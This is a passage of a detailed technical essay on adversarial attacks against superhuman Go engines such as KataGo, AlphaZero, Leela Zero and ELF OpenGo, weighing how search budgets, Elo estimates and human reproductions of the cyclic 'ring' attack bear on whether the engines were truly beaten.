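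This account fits the evidence well. A victim with 16 visits already avoids most of the losing passes, while KataGo's training searches used at least 600. If positions like these had come up regularly, the search would have given the network the right move to copy. Wang is right that search gave the network good training targets, but very few of them seem to have covered such positions. His own team similarly conjectured that self-play rarely produced such games.

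Whether the network alone counts as KataGo also depends on how people use it. Gleave pointed to the KGS bots that play without search. A win over one of those bots is a win over the whole opponent, because the bot uses only the network. Gleave accepted that limited search is otherwise unrealistic. One critic objected that breaking only the policy network doesn't show that the entire system is vulnerable, and Gleave called this "a fair criticism" in xutw21's thread. Wu added that KataGo typically searches millions or tens of millions of positions per move in competitions.

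Gleave justified attacking the network anyway by noting that some game-playing systems use only a network, such as OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, and AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II. These systems have no search to compensate for a blind spot in the network. This is a good reason to study the pass attack, but a win over KataGo's network alone is still not a win over KataGo as its users normally run it, with search.

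He also suspected that search might hide weaknesses without removing them. Search can seldom reach the end of the game, so it relies on the value network's evaluation of unfinished positions, and a badly mistaken network would mislead it. The results at 8 visits partly support him, since a victim that looked fairly safe against the sampling adversary lost most of its games to the recursive one. The argument doesn't fit the pass attack at larger budgets, because two passes end the game and search can reach that point. It applies much better to attacks that depend on the value network misjudging a long fight.

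Gleave conceded in xutw21's thread that "our attack faltering at 128 visits and beyond" was a weakness and said the team was working on it. In the final version, just 32 visits stop the attack. A user called PC_Screen had suggested giving KataGo 100 or more visits as a simple fix, and reported that the GTX 1650, an ordinary gaming graphics card, could run 200 visits a second. At that speed, 32 visits take about a sixth of a second.

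Wu had a different criticism, though he called the research good and interesting overall. He objected to describing KataGo with 64 visits as "near-superhuman" in games like these. He argued that it might be that strong in positions that resemble its training games, but that 64 visits was about the minimum for that level even there. He expected it to need more in stranger positions.

Wu's main example was Mi Yuting's flying dagger, a notoriously complicated opening sequence in which the best moves are often unusual. Several engines modelled on AlphaZero misjudged many of its variations, and experienced humans who had studied them could exploit these mistakes. KataGo handles the opening well only because its developers added training on a set of human-selected variations. Wu also estimated that perhaps once every couple of professional games, even with tens of thousands of playouts, KataGo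 misses a major tactic that the human players judged correctly.

The criticism is a sound warning about ratings, which measure strength in ordinary games. It would be too strict as a condition for a meaningful victory, because every successful exploit takes the engine into positions where it plays badly. A looser condition would require only that the victim be superhuman in ordinary games at the search budget it uses. The pass attack doesn't meet this condition either, because it works only at budgets where its victims aren't superhuman in ordinary games.

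Gleave asked his critics what search budget would convince them. He suggested either 600 visits, which he thought was the upper end of what KataGo used in training, or 10,000 to 100,000. Wu replied that he would "not be so surprised" if a scaled-up attack worked even at 1,500 visits, which training searches were using by then.

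## Attacks on AlphaZero at 800 simulations and on KataGo below 50 visits

Two other studies attacked engines that used search. One attacked AlphaZero running 800 simulations, and the other attacked KataGo running up to 50 visits. It is hard to tell how strong the victim was in either study.

### Best responses and exploitability

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) set out to measure how badly a game-playing program does against the worst opponent it could meet. That opponent plays a best response to the program, which is a strategy that scores as well against it as any strategy can. A best response needn't be good against anyone else. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to someone who always plays rock is to always play paper, which loses every time to scissors.

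A player's exploitability is how much it loses on average to a best response, compared with what perfect play would have earned. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, then

exploitability = 2w − 1

where w is the best response's win rate. A perfect player has an exploitability of 0, and a player that always loses to its best response has an exploitability of 1.

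Go has too many positions for anyone to compute exploitability exactly, so Timbers and colleagues freeze the player and train a second program, the responder, to beat it. Because a true best response would do at least as well, the responder's win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability.

The responder learns in much the same way as AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. The main difference is that the responder's search takes the victim's moves from the victim's policy network. In Go this is essentially the sampling version of A-MCTS, and it has the same drawback of modeling the victim as a player that doesn't search. The responder trained for 100,000 steps, an eighth as many as AlphaZero.

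### The win rate at 800 simulations

The victims were two Go engines that DeepMind had trained by AlphaZero's method. Each used 800 simulations (the same as visits here) per move. AlphaZero MSE used the original training procedure, while AlphaZero TD25 trained its value network on the engine's own estimates from 25 steps later in the game.

A responder trained against 800 simulations from the start won about 20 percent of games against AlphaZero MSE and 40 percent against TD25, even though TD25 was the stronger engine, winning 76.75 percent of its games against MSE.

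The team then tried a curriculum that raised the victim's budget from 1 simulation to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. They report "results around 90%" but don't say at which budget. Wang and colleagues read the accompanying graph as showing a 90 percent win rate against a victim without search and 65 percent against one with 800 simulations. If that reading is right, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.8 without search and at least 0.3 with 800 simulations.

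A 65 percent win rate corresponds to a lead of only about 108 Elo points. If the victim was AlphaZero MSE, as Wang and colleagues assume, then TD25 beats it more often without trying to exploit anything. The responder is unlikely to have been the better player overall, because its training was short, but Timbers and colleagues report no games against a weaker third player that would confirm this. They also don't describe how the responder wins.

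### How strong was the replica?

The appendix to *Approximate exploitability* identifies AlphaZero MSE as the engine that Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021) compared with their own program in *Student of Games*. Wang and colleagues call it a replica of AlphaZero. They had to estimate its strength indirectly because it is proprietary and has never played a human or KataGo.

Schmid and colleagues had included Pachi and GnuGo, two much weaker open-source programs, in their tournament. One of Wang and colleagues' estimates goes through Pachi with 10,000 simulations. They do the sums in a slightly different order, but the calculation amounts to this:

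1. Pachi's developers report that it holds a rank of 2-dan, a strong amateur level, on the KGS server with roughly this much search. Wang and colleagues treat this as a European 2-dan rank, which is 2200 on the European Go Federation's rating scale.
2. Europe's top professional has 2830 on that scale. Under the federation's formula, the odds in his favour against Pachi are ((3300 − 2200) / (3300 − 2830))⁷, or about 385 to 1. This is equivalent to a lead of 1,034 Elo points.
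3. His rating on goratings.org is 2979, which puts Pachi at 1945.
4. The replica is 1,868 points above Pachi in the tournament ratings, which puts it at 3813.

The top human was rated 3845 at the time, so the replica would be almost exactly as strong. The same calculation gives very different answers with other reference players. The table includes the rating each calculation implies for the reference player itself.

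| Reference player | Assumed human rank | Its implied rating | Replica's lead | Replica's rating | Replica's expected score against the top human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachi, 10,000 simulations | 2-dan | 1945 | 1,868 | 3813 | 45% |
| Pachi, 100,000 simulations | at most 4-dan | 2189 | 1,230 | 3419 | 8% |
| GnuGo, level 10 | 10 to 11 kyu | 1075 | 2,099 | 3174 | 2% |

The estimates disagree because the human ranks and the engine tournament give different distances between the reference players. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 simulations adds 244 points to Pachi's rating by human ranks but 638 in the tournament, and that 394-point difference is the whole gap between the first two estimates. For GnuGo, the human ranks give the larger distance, putting it 870 points below Pachi with 10,000 simulations, while the tournament puts it 231 below. Scaling all the tournament differences by one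 factor therefore can't reconcile the three estimates.

The rating gaps are also too large to measure well. A player 1,868 Elo points behind should win about one game in 47,000, so a tournament of realistic size can't distinguish that gap from a much larger or smaller one. An error of one dan in Pachi's assumed rank would move the first estimate by about another 100 points.

Wang and colleagues also tried a chain of comparisons through Lee Sedol, a former top professional. It starts from the replica with 16,000 simulations, which is 1,040 points stronger than with 800. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero in 60 of 100 games. That version was 761 points above the AlphaGo that beat Lee four games to one in 2016. Combining these differences puts the replica with 800 simulations 31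 points above Lee.

This chain rates AlphaGo at one second of thinking per move, but it places Lee 240 points lower based on a match in which each side had two hours plus overtime. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they are extrapolating to a hypothetical match at one second per move. If AlphaGo gained 100 points for each doubling of its thinking time, it would be about 590 points stronger at a minute per move than at a second. Lee's rating would rise by the same amount, and the replica would be about 560 points below him.

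There is some reason to think the replica was very strong. Timbers's team told Wang's team that they had used AlphaZero's original code and checked that the reproduction was exact. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) calls AlphaZero's performance superhuman and uses it as the benchmark in Go with 800 simulations per move, but doesn't test it against humans at that budget. In its 100 games against AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero had a minute per move, enough for about 960,000 visits.

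In their main text, Wang and colleagues describe the replica as at least a top-200 professional and possibly superhuman, but their lowest estimate puts it only in the top 300. With a larger budget of 16,000 simulations, even the GnuGo estimate rises to 4214, which implies an expected score of 89 percent against the top human. If the responder had still won most games at that budget, it would have beaten a victim that was superhuman by all three estimates in the table.

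### Adding two stones to the board

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took positions from existing games, added one or two pointless stones in areas that already clearly belonged to one side, and checked whether KataGo then chose a losing move. They did not train a program to play against KataGo.

A second copy of KataGo, with 800 simulations, acted as judge. A position counted as a success only if it met these conditions:

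- The judge's estimated chance of winning changed by at most 10 percentage points when the stones were added.
- KataGo chose a good move in the original position.
- KataGo's move in the altered position cost at least 50 percentage points.
- The original good move was still good in the altered position, and the new move would have been bad in the original one too.

In the paper's main example, KataGo with 50 simulations can capture a large white group. After the team adds one stone of each colour far from the fight, KataGo saves four of its own stones instead and lets the white group live.

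The table shows the share of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games in which the search found at least one such position. The ratings come from the ladder for the 2022 KataGo network, mostly by interpolation. They are only a rough guide, because Lan and colleagues say only that their network has 40 blocks, and KataGo has had many 40-block networks.

| KataGo's simulations | Approximate rating | Success with one stone | Success with two stones |
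|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 2738 | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 2990 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 3140 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 3460 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 3700 | 21% | 68% |

A game counts toward these percentages if the engine made a bad move in even one of its altered positions, so they aren't win rates. Each game offered about 600,000 such positions on average. At 50 simulations the program tried almost 90,000 of them per game on average, compared with about 3,300 at 5 simulations. The abstract gives 58 percent as the share of games in which KataGo with 50 simulations plays a losing move, but in the results that is the share in which it badly misjudges who is winning, and the share with a losing move is 68 percent.

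Lan and colleagues give no success rates above 50 simulations. They show one mistake at 100 simulations, which they describe as hard for humans to verify. The success rate falls steeply between 25 and 50 simulations, which suggests that the attack would succeed much less often at a few hundred, but nobody has published a test of this.

They argue that 50 simulations is enough for superhuman play, citing the engine that Schrittwieser and colleagues built, but that engine used 50 simulations only for Atari video games and used 800 for Go. On the KataGo ladder, the expected score against the top human is about 30 percent at 50 visits and about 10 percent at 25.

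### The judge had more search than the player

The judge's budget was 16 times the player's, which is worth more than 900 Elo points on the ladder. Lan and colleagues also made the judge consider the best move from the original position, in case the added stones had misled it too. If the judge's evaluation barely changes, a much stronger player who is shown the right move can still win, but the position may have become much harder for a player with 50 simulations.

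This seems to have happened in the main example, where the added stones made the policy network's prior for the capturing move too small for 50 simulations to discover that the move was good. A saving move with a prior of 1 percent can need about 500 playouts before the search tries it, so a budget of 50 misses it, but a budget of 800 may not. The experiment shows that KataGo is fragile at low budgets, since it played well at the same budget before the stones were added, but it doesn't show that a superhuman player made the mistake.

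Lan and colleagues also asked three amateurs, ranked from 2-kyu to 5-dan, to check 100 randomly chosen examples. The amateurs quickly agreed that the added stones were pointless in 90 percent of them. They could confirm all the mistakes by networks without search, but only 70 percent of those by engines that searched. This is good evidence that many of the mistakes were simple. However, the amateurs saw KataGo's original move alongside the bad one, and choosing between two moves is much easier than finding the right one on a full board.

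### An unrealistic move history

KataGo's network takes both the stones on the board and recent moves as input. Lan and colleagues added their stones as the last two moves of the game, so in the input KataGo itself has just wasted a turn. In the one-stone version, KataGo has either placed the pointless stone or passed. Wang and colleagues object that this history is unrealistic, and that an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

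Lan and colleagues' own results partly support the objection, because they found that the engines relied heavily on the last move. In their main example, KataGo finds the capture even without search if its input shows a nearby white move as the most recent one. When they averaged the network's output over two versions of the history, the attack's success rate against the network alone fell from 84 to 58 percent with one stone and from 100 to 89 percent with two. The misleading history therefore explains only some of the mistakes.

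They also acknowledge that they had no way to steer KataGo into these positions during a game. Although their study found losing moves, it did not include a win against KataGo.

### What a search budget needs alongside it

The replica with 800 simulations has an estimated rating between 3,174 and 3,813 by the Pachi and GnuGo chains. The 2022 KataGo network reaches that range on the ladder with between 11 and 70 visits, and would be at about 4,630 with 800. A visit count can therefore mislead readers by a factor of ten or more if they don't know which network was searching.

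To make a budget interpretable, researchers need to publish the exact network, the number of visits it used in the reported games, and its results against players of known strength. Those results are useful only if the opponents are close enough in strength for both sides to win a fair number of games. DeepMind could easily have supplied them, since KataGo is free to download. A hundred games between the replica and an evenly matched KataGo would have placed the replica on the ladder to within about 70 points, whereas the highest and lowest estimates in the table are 639 points apart.

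## The cyclic attack, from no search to ten million visits

After the pass attack, Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so it could no longer lose by passing too early, then trained a new adversary against the patched version. The new adversary wins by capturing a very large group of stones. It still wins most of its games when KataGo searches far more than it needs to beat any human.

### One game, from bait to capture

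FAR AI's *Game analysis* goes through a typical game, with commentary by Kellin Pelrine, the team's 6-dan Go expert. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move and the adversary played White with 600.

The adversary's opening was poor. By move 9, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90 percent, and Pelrine thought a strong human would also have had a large advantage.

At move 20 the adversary began building a small group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal standards, but it served as bait. KataGo surrounded it with black stones, which eventually joined into a ring. Meanwhile the adversary played mostly near the edges and left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects this made KataGo confident enough in the centre to ignore later moves there.

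At move 74 the adversary started using its "dead" stones to help surround the ring. This took more than a hundred moves, and until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. The saving moves were simple, and Pelrine thinks someone who had played for only a few months might have found them, but KataGo played elsewhere. After move 189 KataGo could no longer save the ring, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

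KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of such a game, and the estimate often stays high until one move before the capture. Sometimes it swings back and forth before it finally falls. In a game with 4,096 visits that FAR AI also published, KataGo's estimate was 91 percent at move 248, below 1 percent at move 250 and above 99 percent at move 254. It swung three more times before the adversary captured the ring at move 273.

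### Why rings confuse the network

David Wu hypothesizes that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone along the group. In a ring, the information would return to where it started. Because the network has no way to detect that it has already counted those liberties, it would count them several times and rate the group as very safe. Rings are rare in normal games, so self-play would seldom have corrected the mistake.

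Wang and colleagues found good evidence that the ring itself is the problem. They took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring. The change moved the score by at most one point and did not affect which groups were alive, how many liberties they had or which moves were best. But many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently.

The adversary builds rings only on boards of at least 12×12, and those are the only sizes on which it beat KataGo at 8,192 visits.

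### How training produced the attack

The passing patch weakens KataGo only slightly. The patched engine won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when both had 2,048 visits, which puts it about 27 Elo points behind.

The new adversary trained only against patched victims, first without search and then with budgets that rose in steps to 131,072 visits.

Pelrine looked at sample games from throughout this training. By about 220 million training steps, the adversary was consistently beating the strongest network when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to build a large group with few liberties, which usually wasn't a ring. This tactic won almost no games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

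From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly used rings, but it struggled against victims with search until nearly 500 million. Pelrine attributes this to its traps being too shallow. The attacks that worked against 4,096 visits left at least three moves between KataGo's decisive mistake and the capture, and many of the adversary's earlier traps left fewer. Towards the end of training, the adversary began setting deeper traps, and its win rate against searching victims rose sharply.

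Training the adversary took about 2,223 V100 GPU-days, or 14 percent of the compute that Wang and colleagues estimate went into KataGo's network. The pass attack needed less than a hundredth as much, mostly because playing against victims with large search budgets takes a lot of compute. An earlier version of the cyclic adversary, trained with 7.6 percent of KataGo's estimated compute, won 94 percent of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits.

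Even with that much training, the adversary did not become a strong player in its own right. In a month on the KGS server, it played more than 2,300 games against people and was ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. A novice on the research team also beat it as both Black and White. The adversary predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo, which may have hurt its results a little.

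### The win-rate curve

The table shows the fully trained adversary's results against the 2022 network when the adversary used 600 visits per move. The 95 percent intervals are exact binomial intervals calculated from the number of games. Asterisks mark ratings extrapolated from 4,096 visits at 148 points per doubling of visits, with no deduction for using several search threads.

| Victim visits | Victim's estimated rating | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
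|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 2738 | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096, with the passing patch | about 5100 | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% | 94–97% |
| 4,096 | 5124 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1,000,000 | 6300* | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10,000,000 | 6800* | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

The results without the patch matter because the patch itself creates a weakness. Sometimes neither player can safely move in part of the board, and the right choice is to pass. The patched KataGo has to play there anyway and loses its stones. Another adversary that Wang and colleagues trained beat the patched KataGo by setting up this situation, but lost to the unpatched version. The cyclic adversary does slightly better against the unpatched version, so it doesn't depend on this flaw.

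The drop between 4,096 and one million visits is too large to be chance, but the drop between one million and ten million could easily be chance, because each result comes from only 50 games. An appendix to the paper gives the win rate at ten million visits as 76.7 percent. That is well within the interval for the ten-million-visit result, but it isn't a possible result from 50 games, so it must come from a different sample or be an error. Even at the bottom of the interval, the adversary wins more than half its games.

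Most of the games are very one-sided. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* lists eight games at ten million visits. The adversary won six, by 89.5 to 167.5 points, and lost two, by 127.5 and 282.5. The adversary gives KataGo most of the board while setting the trap, so it has almost nothing left if the trap fails.

### Ten million visits and 1,024 threads

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The shortest of the listed games lasted 306 moves, about half of them KataGo's, so the game would have taken about six days on such a computer. ELF OpenGo used 80,000 visits per move when it beat professionals, less than a hundredth as many.

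Wang and colleagues ran KataGo's search on 10 threads at one million visits and 1,024 threads at ten million to finish the games in a reasonable time. They used a single thread in most of their other experiments.

Extra threads save time but make each visit less useful. With one thread, the search uses the results of all earlier visits to select the next position to examine. With 1,024 threads, it selects hundreds of positions before the results of the others are available. Wu, posting as lightvector in *A new run of KataGo released*, warned that more threads make an engine "much weaker per visit". The extra threads are worth using only if they allow enough additional visits to offset this loss.

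KataGo at ten million visits was therefore weaker than it would have been with one thread and unlimited time. It was still almost certainly superhuman, even after subtracting the 2,000 points estimated earlier for threads. The threads matter more for the shape of the curve, because the last two points differ in both visits and threads. If KataGo had used one thread at ten million visits, the adversary's win rate might have been lower than 72 percent.

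### Why a win rate can fall as search grows

The win rate may be falling because KataGo detects the danger more often when it searches more, but Wang and colleagues point out three other possible causes of the same curve.

#### The adversary predicts the victim less accurately

The adversary usually predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo did no search, and these predictions become less accurate as KataGo searches more. When an older version of the cyclic adversary simulated the victim's full search instead, it won all 90 games at every budget tested up to 128 visits. That method required too much compute to test further.

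At one million visits the adversary lost 9 of its 50 games. Five of those losses were the games mentioned earlier, in which it had a won position with a ring already trapped, then let the ring escape. It found the right move in those games when it simulated enough of KataGo's search. If it had won all five, its win rate would have been 92 percent instead of 82.

Bad prediction could therefore explain more than half of the drop from 97.3 percent. This estimate is rough, because the adversary would probably have won some more games at 4,096 visits too if it had predicted better. It also might not have won all five games after finding the right move.

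#### The victim plays differently from those in training

The adversary trained against victims with at most 131,072 visits, and ten million is 76 times as many. A victim with that much search may respond to the adversary's usual bait in ways that never came up in its training.

The adversary's history suggests that the victim's search budget during training matters. An earlier version, trained against a victim using at most 256 visits, won 72.6 percent of 548 games against the patched KataGo at 2,048 visits. The final version won 95.7 percent at 4,096 visits, but it had also trained for longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the victim's search during training. Still, a curve for one adversary shows only how often that adversary wins. Another trained against a victim using ten million visits might win more often, though the training would take an enormous amount of compute.

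#### The victim forms fewer rings

More search might change KataGo's style so that it forms fewer rings, even if it judges them no better. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and so rarely eats a poisonous one, even if they are bad at telling which ones are poisonous.

As the adversary's training went on, it began to win less often against an early, weak KataGo network. That network made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group under attack. It didn't seem to recognize the traps any better than later networks did.

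KataGo showed little sign of avoiding rings at 1,600 visits. Pelrine examined ten games that the adversary lost at that budget, and in every one KataGo had formed a ring or was one stone short of it. In four of them the adversary missed a chance to capture the ring. In the other six KataGo broke out, but mostly with moves that would also make sense for a player tidying up a won game, so it may not have detected the danger to the ring. These ten games can't show what happens at a million visits.

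### Giving KataGo more time in lost positions

To get around these problems, Wang and colleagues ran the test described earlier, giving KataGo more visits at the last point where it could have avoided a loss. The adversary makes no moves in this test and the danger is already on the board, so neither the adversary's predictions nor KataGo's tendency toward rings can affect the result.

They first used ten positions and later added six in which only three moves separated KataGo's mistake from the capture, to see whether such shallow traps would work against a victim with more search.

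| Visits | Solved, first ten positions | Solved, six shallow traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

KataGo solved the last of the shallow traps at 2.5 million visits, after failing at one million. Progress was slightly uneven. In one of the first ten positions, KataGo preferred a winning move at 50,000 visits, switched to an inconclusive one at 100,000 and returned to a winning one at 250,000. Overall, though, search clearly helps KataGo with the traps themselves, so at least part of the fall in the adversary's win rate probably comes from a real improvement in KataGo's play.

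These games came from the older adversary, which had trained against a victim using at most 256 visits. The fully trained adversary sets deeper traps. Wang and colleagues compared 25 of the older adversary's wins with 25 of the fully trained adversary's wins against KataGo at ten million visits. The average number of moves between the decisive mistake and the capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4, and every game at ten million visits had at least five such moves. Some of this increase may be because KataGo escapes shallow traps when it searches more, so it loses only to deep ones.

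The team then took five positions from random games that the fully trained adversary had won against KataGo with one million visits. They gave KataGo one billion visits, a thousand times its budget in the games, to find a winning move in each. It chose a losing move in all five. On a high-end home computer, each search would take more than four days.

Five positions are too few to show that a billion visits never help. If KataGo could solve half of such positions, it would fail five in a row about 3 percent of the time. But given this result, a realistic increase in search is very unlikely to remove the weakness.

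KataGo probably did try the saving move at one billion visits, since in the simplified two-move example used earlier, a search that long would try any move with a prior above about 0.0006 percent. It more likely failed because the value network keeps rating the ring as safe in the positions that follow the losing move, and few lines go deep enough to reach the capture. The search then doesn't favor the saving move, because the ring is rated safe without it. In the pass attack, by contrast, the end of the game was only two moves away.

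### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary against two other engines without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits, and 5 of 142 (3.5 percent) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. The adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves, which must have made it less effective.

These win rates would be impressive for a human. By the Elo formula, a 3.5 percent win rate against ELF OpenGo, which has an estimated rating of 4395, corresponds to a rating of about 3820, close to that of the top human in 2022. The adversary plays like a beginner in normal games and won these games by capturing rings, so both engines clearly share some of KataGo's weakness. All three engines use convolutional networks and learned through self-play.

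The results are much weaker as victories over Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, because an adversary that loses more than 90 percent of its games hasn't shown that it can reliably beat either engine. The low win rates could mean that these engines handle rings better, that they form fewer rings, or that the adversary predicts their moves badly. Training an adversary against each engine would help to separate these explanations.

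### What remains of the objection about search

Critics of the pass attack said it worked only because KataGo was barely searching. In the LessWrong discussion of the first paper by Wang and colleagues, one commenter noted that people rarely run KataGo with so few visits, and called search "a perfectly good way to fix it". This objection doesn't apply to the cyclic attack on the 2022 network, because the adversary wins 97.3 percent of the time even at 4,096 visits, where the network is far above the superhuman threshold.

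Another commenter in the same thread accepted that an early version of the cyclic attack had beaten a clearly superhuman KataGo, but said that people typically use much more search. The results at one million and ten million visits deal with that objection too. Adam Gleave had earlier suggested that 600 visits, or 10,000 to 100,000, might convince the critics. The adversary also passed the higher of these tests, since it had to win more than 75 percent of its games at 65,536 visits before its training could move on to 131,072.

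The victim was still one fixed network that could not learn from its losses. KataGo's developers have since trained newer networks on ring positions. This weakened the original attack, but Tseng and colleagues later trained an adversary that won 56 percent of its games against one of those networks with 65,536 visits.

The adversary also needed about a million training games, and it used a copy of KataGo's network on every move. Its results don't show whether a person could win the same way without computer help during the game.

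## Human wins against engines searching 100,000 visits

By February 2023 Kellin Pelrine, the 6-dan amateur on Wang's team, had learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games and had beaten several engines with it. He had no computer help while he played, according to *Human games*, a page on the project website.

| Opponent | Visits per move | Pelrine's results |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100,000 | won the published game, number of attempts not given |
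| Leela Zero | 100,000 | won the published game, number of attempts not given |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 | won 6 of 9 |
| JBXKata005, a KataGo bot on KGS | unpublished | won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 with 3, 5 and 9 extra stones | unpublished | won at all three handicaps |

The KataGo network in the first game was b18c384nbt-uec, which David Wu trained for a tournament. It should be at least as strong as the 2022 network. The page lists only the visit count for Leela Zero, and it lists no clock or server for any game with a fixed budget.

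### What a single win can show

By the same extrapolation, the 2022 network would be rated about 5,800 at 100,000 visits. The top human of 2022 would expect to beat it about once in 80,000 games, and Pelrine is far weaker than that player. If his rank is equivalent to a European 6-dan, the conversion that Wang and colleagues used for Pachi puts him at roughly 2,500, about 240 points below KataGo without search.

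One win at 100,000 visits is therefore strong evidence that he was exploiting a weakness, even if he needed many attempts, but it is weak evidence of how often the attack works at that budget. The nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits are better evidence of reliability, though six wins in nine games are compatible with a true win rate between 30 and 93 percent.

It is also uncertain whether Leela Zero is superhuman at 4,096 visits. With up to 40,000 visits, it won most of its games against the 2022 KataGo network at 128 visits, which suggests a rating above 4,020. Subtracting 148 points for each halving of visits gives a minimum of about 3,500 at 4,096 visits, below the top human's 3,845. The same calculation gives at least 4,200 at 100,000 visits, so the single win at that budget is better evidence that a human beat a superhuman engine.

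The trained adversary did badly against Leela Zero. Pelrine's wins also make it less likely that this was because Leela Zero handles rings better than KataGo. In the LessWrong discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023), an experienced player who had watched both kinds of game suggested that the adversary had memorised specific sequences for setting up the ring. A human who understands the idea can adapt when a different engine replies differently.

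### The plan of the game against KataGo

Pelrine played White. By move 36 he had a small group in the upper right as bait. By move 95 he had arranged the stones so that KataGo's best move was to complete the ring around it. By move 122 his own stones surrounded the ring, and he had to secure the capture before KataGo detected the danger. By move 210 KataGo could no longer save any of its stones in the upper right, and it resigned.

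At the same time, he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. He failed to do this in his one loss to JBXKata005, where he captured the ring but the bot still had more points.

The win over Leela Zero at 100,000 visits followed the same plan with more risk. At move 95 Pelrine started surrounding the ring instead of making a safe connecting move. At move 156 Leela Zero could still have survived by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it missed the chance and resigned at move 199.

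### How strong was JBXKata005?

JBXKata005, a custom version of KataGo with no connection to the researchers, was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. *Human games* says Pelrine played it under "standard human conditions". The bot's network, visits and time control appear to be unpublished.

The strongest bot on KGS in early 2023 was ranked 9 dan, but this doesn't show whether it was superhuman, because official KGS ranks stop there. KataGo bots without search ranked between 31st and 35th on the server in 2022. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues ran a bot there that they estimated to be about as strong as a top professional. It peaked at 9th place, behind several KataGo bots whose settings are also unknown. The strongest bot of early 2023 was therefore probably at least close to superhuman, but the comparison is loose because the bots on the server may have improved between 2023 and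 2024.

The bot had probably also not been trained against the attack. KataGo's public training run began including ring positions in December 2022, but a poster in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023) assumed that the KGS bots had not yet been updated.

The 14 wins are the best evidence that a human can use the attack reliably. Even allowing for chance, they imply a win rate of at least 68 percent against this bot. But without knowing the bot's search budget, nobody can tell how strong an opponent it was.

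### Why the handicap games matter

In handicap games, the stronger amateur usually gives one stone for each rank of difference, so a 6-dan would give nine stones to an average club player of about 4 kyu. Pelrine gave nine stones to a 9-dan bot and won.

The game in which he gave the bot nine stones makes it very implausible that he won the even games because he was simply the better player or because the bot was running with weak settings. To win that game on skill alone, he would have to be about nine ranks stronger than the best bot on the server. Wang and colleagues note that a professional with nine extra stones would beat any opponent, human or program, virtually every time. Even Shin Jin-seo took two stones from KataGo in 2026 and still lost one game in three.

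The handicap made the plan harder in some ways. Nine black stones already surrounded the area where Pelrine wanted his bait, and he had to capture enough to make up for the bot's lead. At move 141 his encirclement still had several defects, and the bot could easily have lived inside it or captured important stones. It did neither and resigned after losing the ring at move 227.

JBXKata005's large lead in the handicap games may also have helped Pelrine. If the bot used KataGo's setting for searching less when far ahead, it had a smaller search budget for much of a handicap game than it would have had in a close one. So although the handicap games show that Pelrine was exploiting a specific weakness, they don't show how much search the attack can overcome.

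### Other players and other engines

Other people began using the attack before Pelrine's games became widely known. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on the forum of the Online Go Server (OGS), players worked out a method from the adversary's published games. One suggested surrounding KataGo's ring from both outside and inside. Another tried something similar and captured a large group but lost the game. Later in the thread, a player posted a win against a KataGo bot with 50 playouts.

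The 2022 network would be rated about 3,700 at that budget, slightly below the top human, so this was probably not a win over a superhuman engine. It may be the win that *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* credits to a 5-kyu player on OGS. If so, the winner was an amateur who would normally have no chance against such a bot.

Wang and colleagues list independent human wins against four engines besides KataGo: ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. They don't give the engines' search budgets. The wins show that the weakness is common, but without those budgets they can't count as wins over superhuman opponents.

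The evidence for Golaxy, another strong Chinese engine, is weaker. *Adversarial policies in Go*, on the project website, includes it among the engines vulnerable to cyclic attacks, but the paper's list of human wins omits it. In the comments on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a member of Wang's team cited a video in which Golaxy and FineArt misjudge ring positions. He pointed out that this doesn't necessarily mean someone could reach such a position in a real game. The person who posted the video also appeared to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them nine stones.

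### Repeating the attacks on later networks

Pelrine later studied the adversaries that Tseng and colleagues had trained against newer engines, and again played without computer help. He played most of his games against KataGo's December 2023 network, which had trained on ring positions and is estimated to be superhuman at 64 or more visits.

| Attack | Victim | Visits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
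| Gift attack | KataGo, December 2023 | 1 | won |
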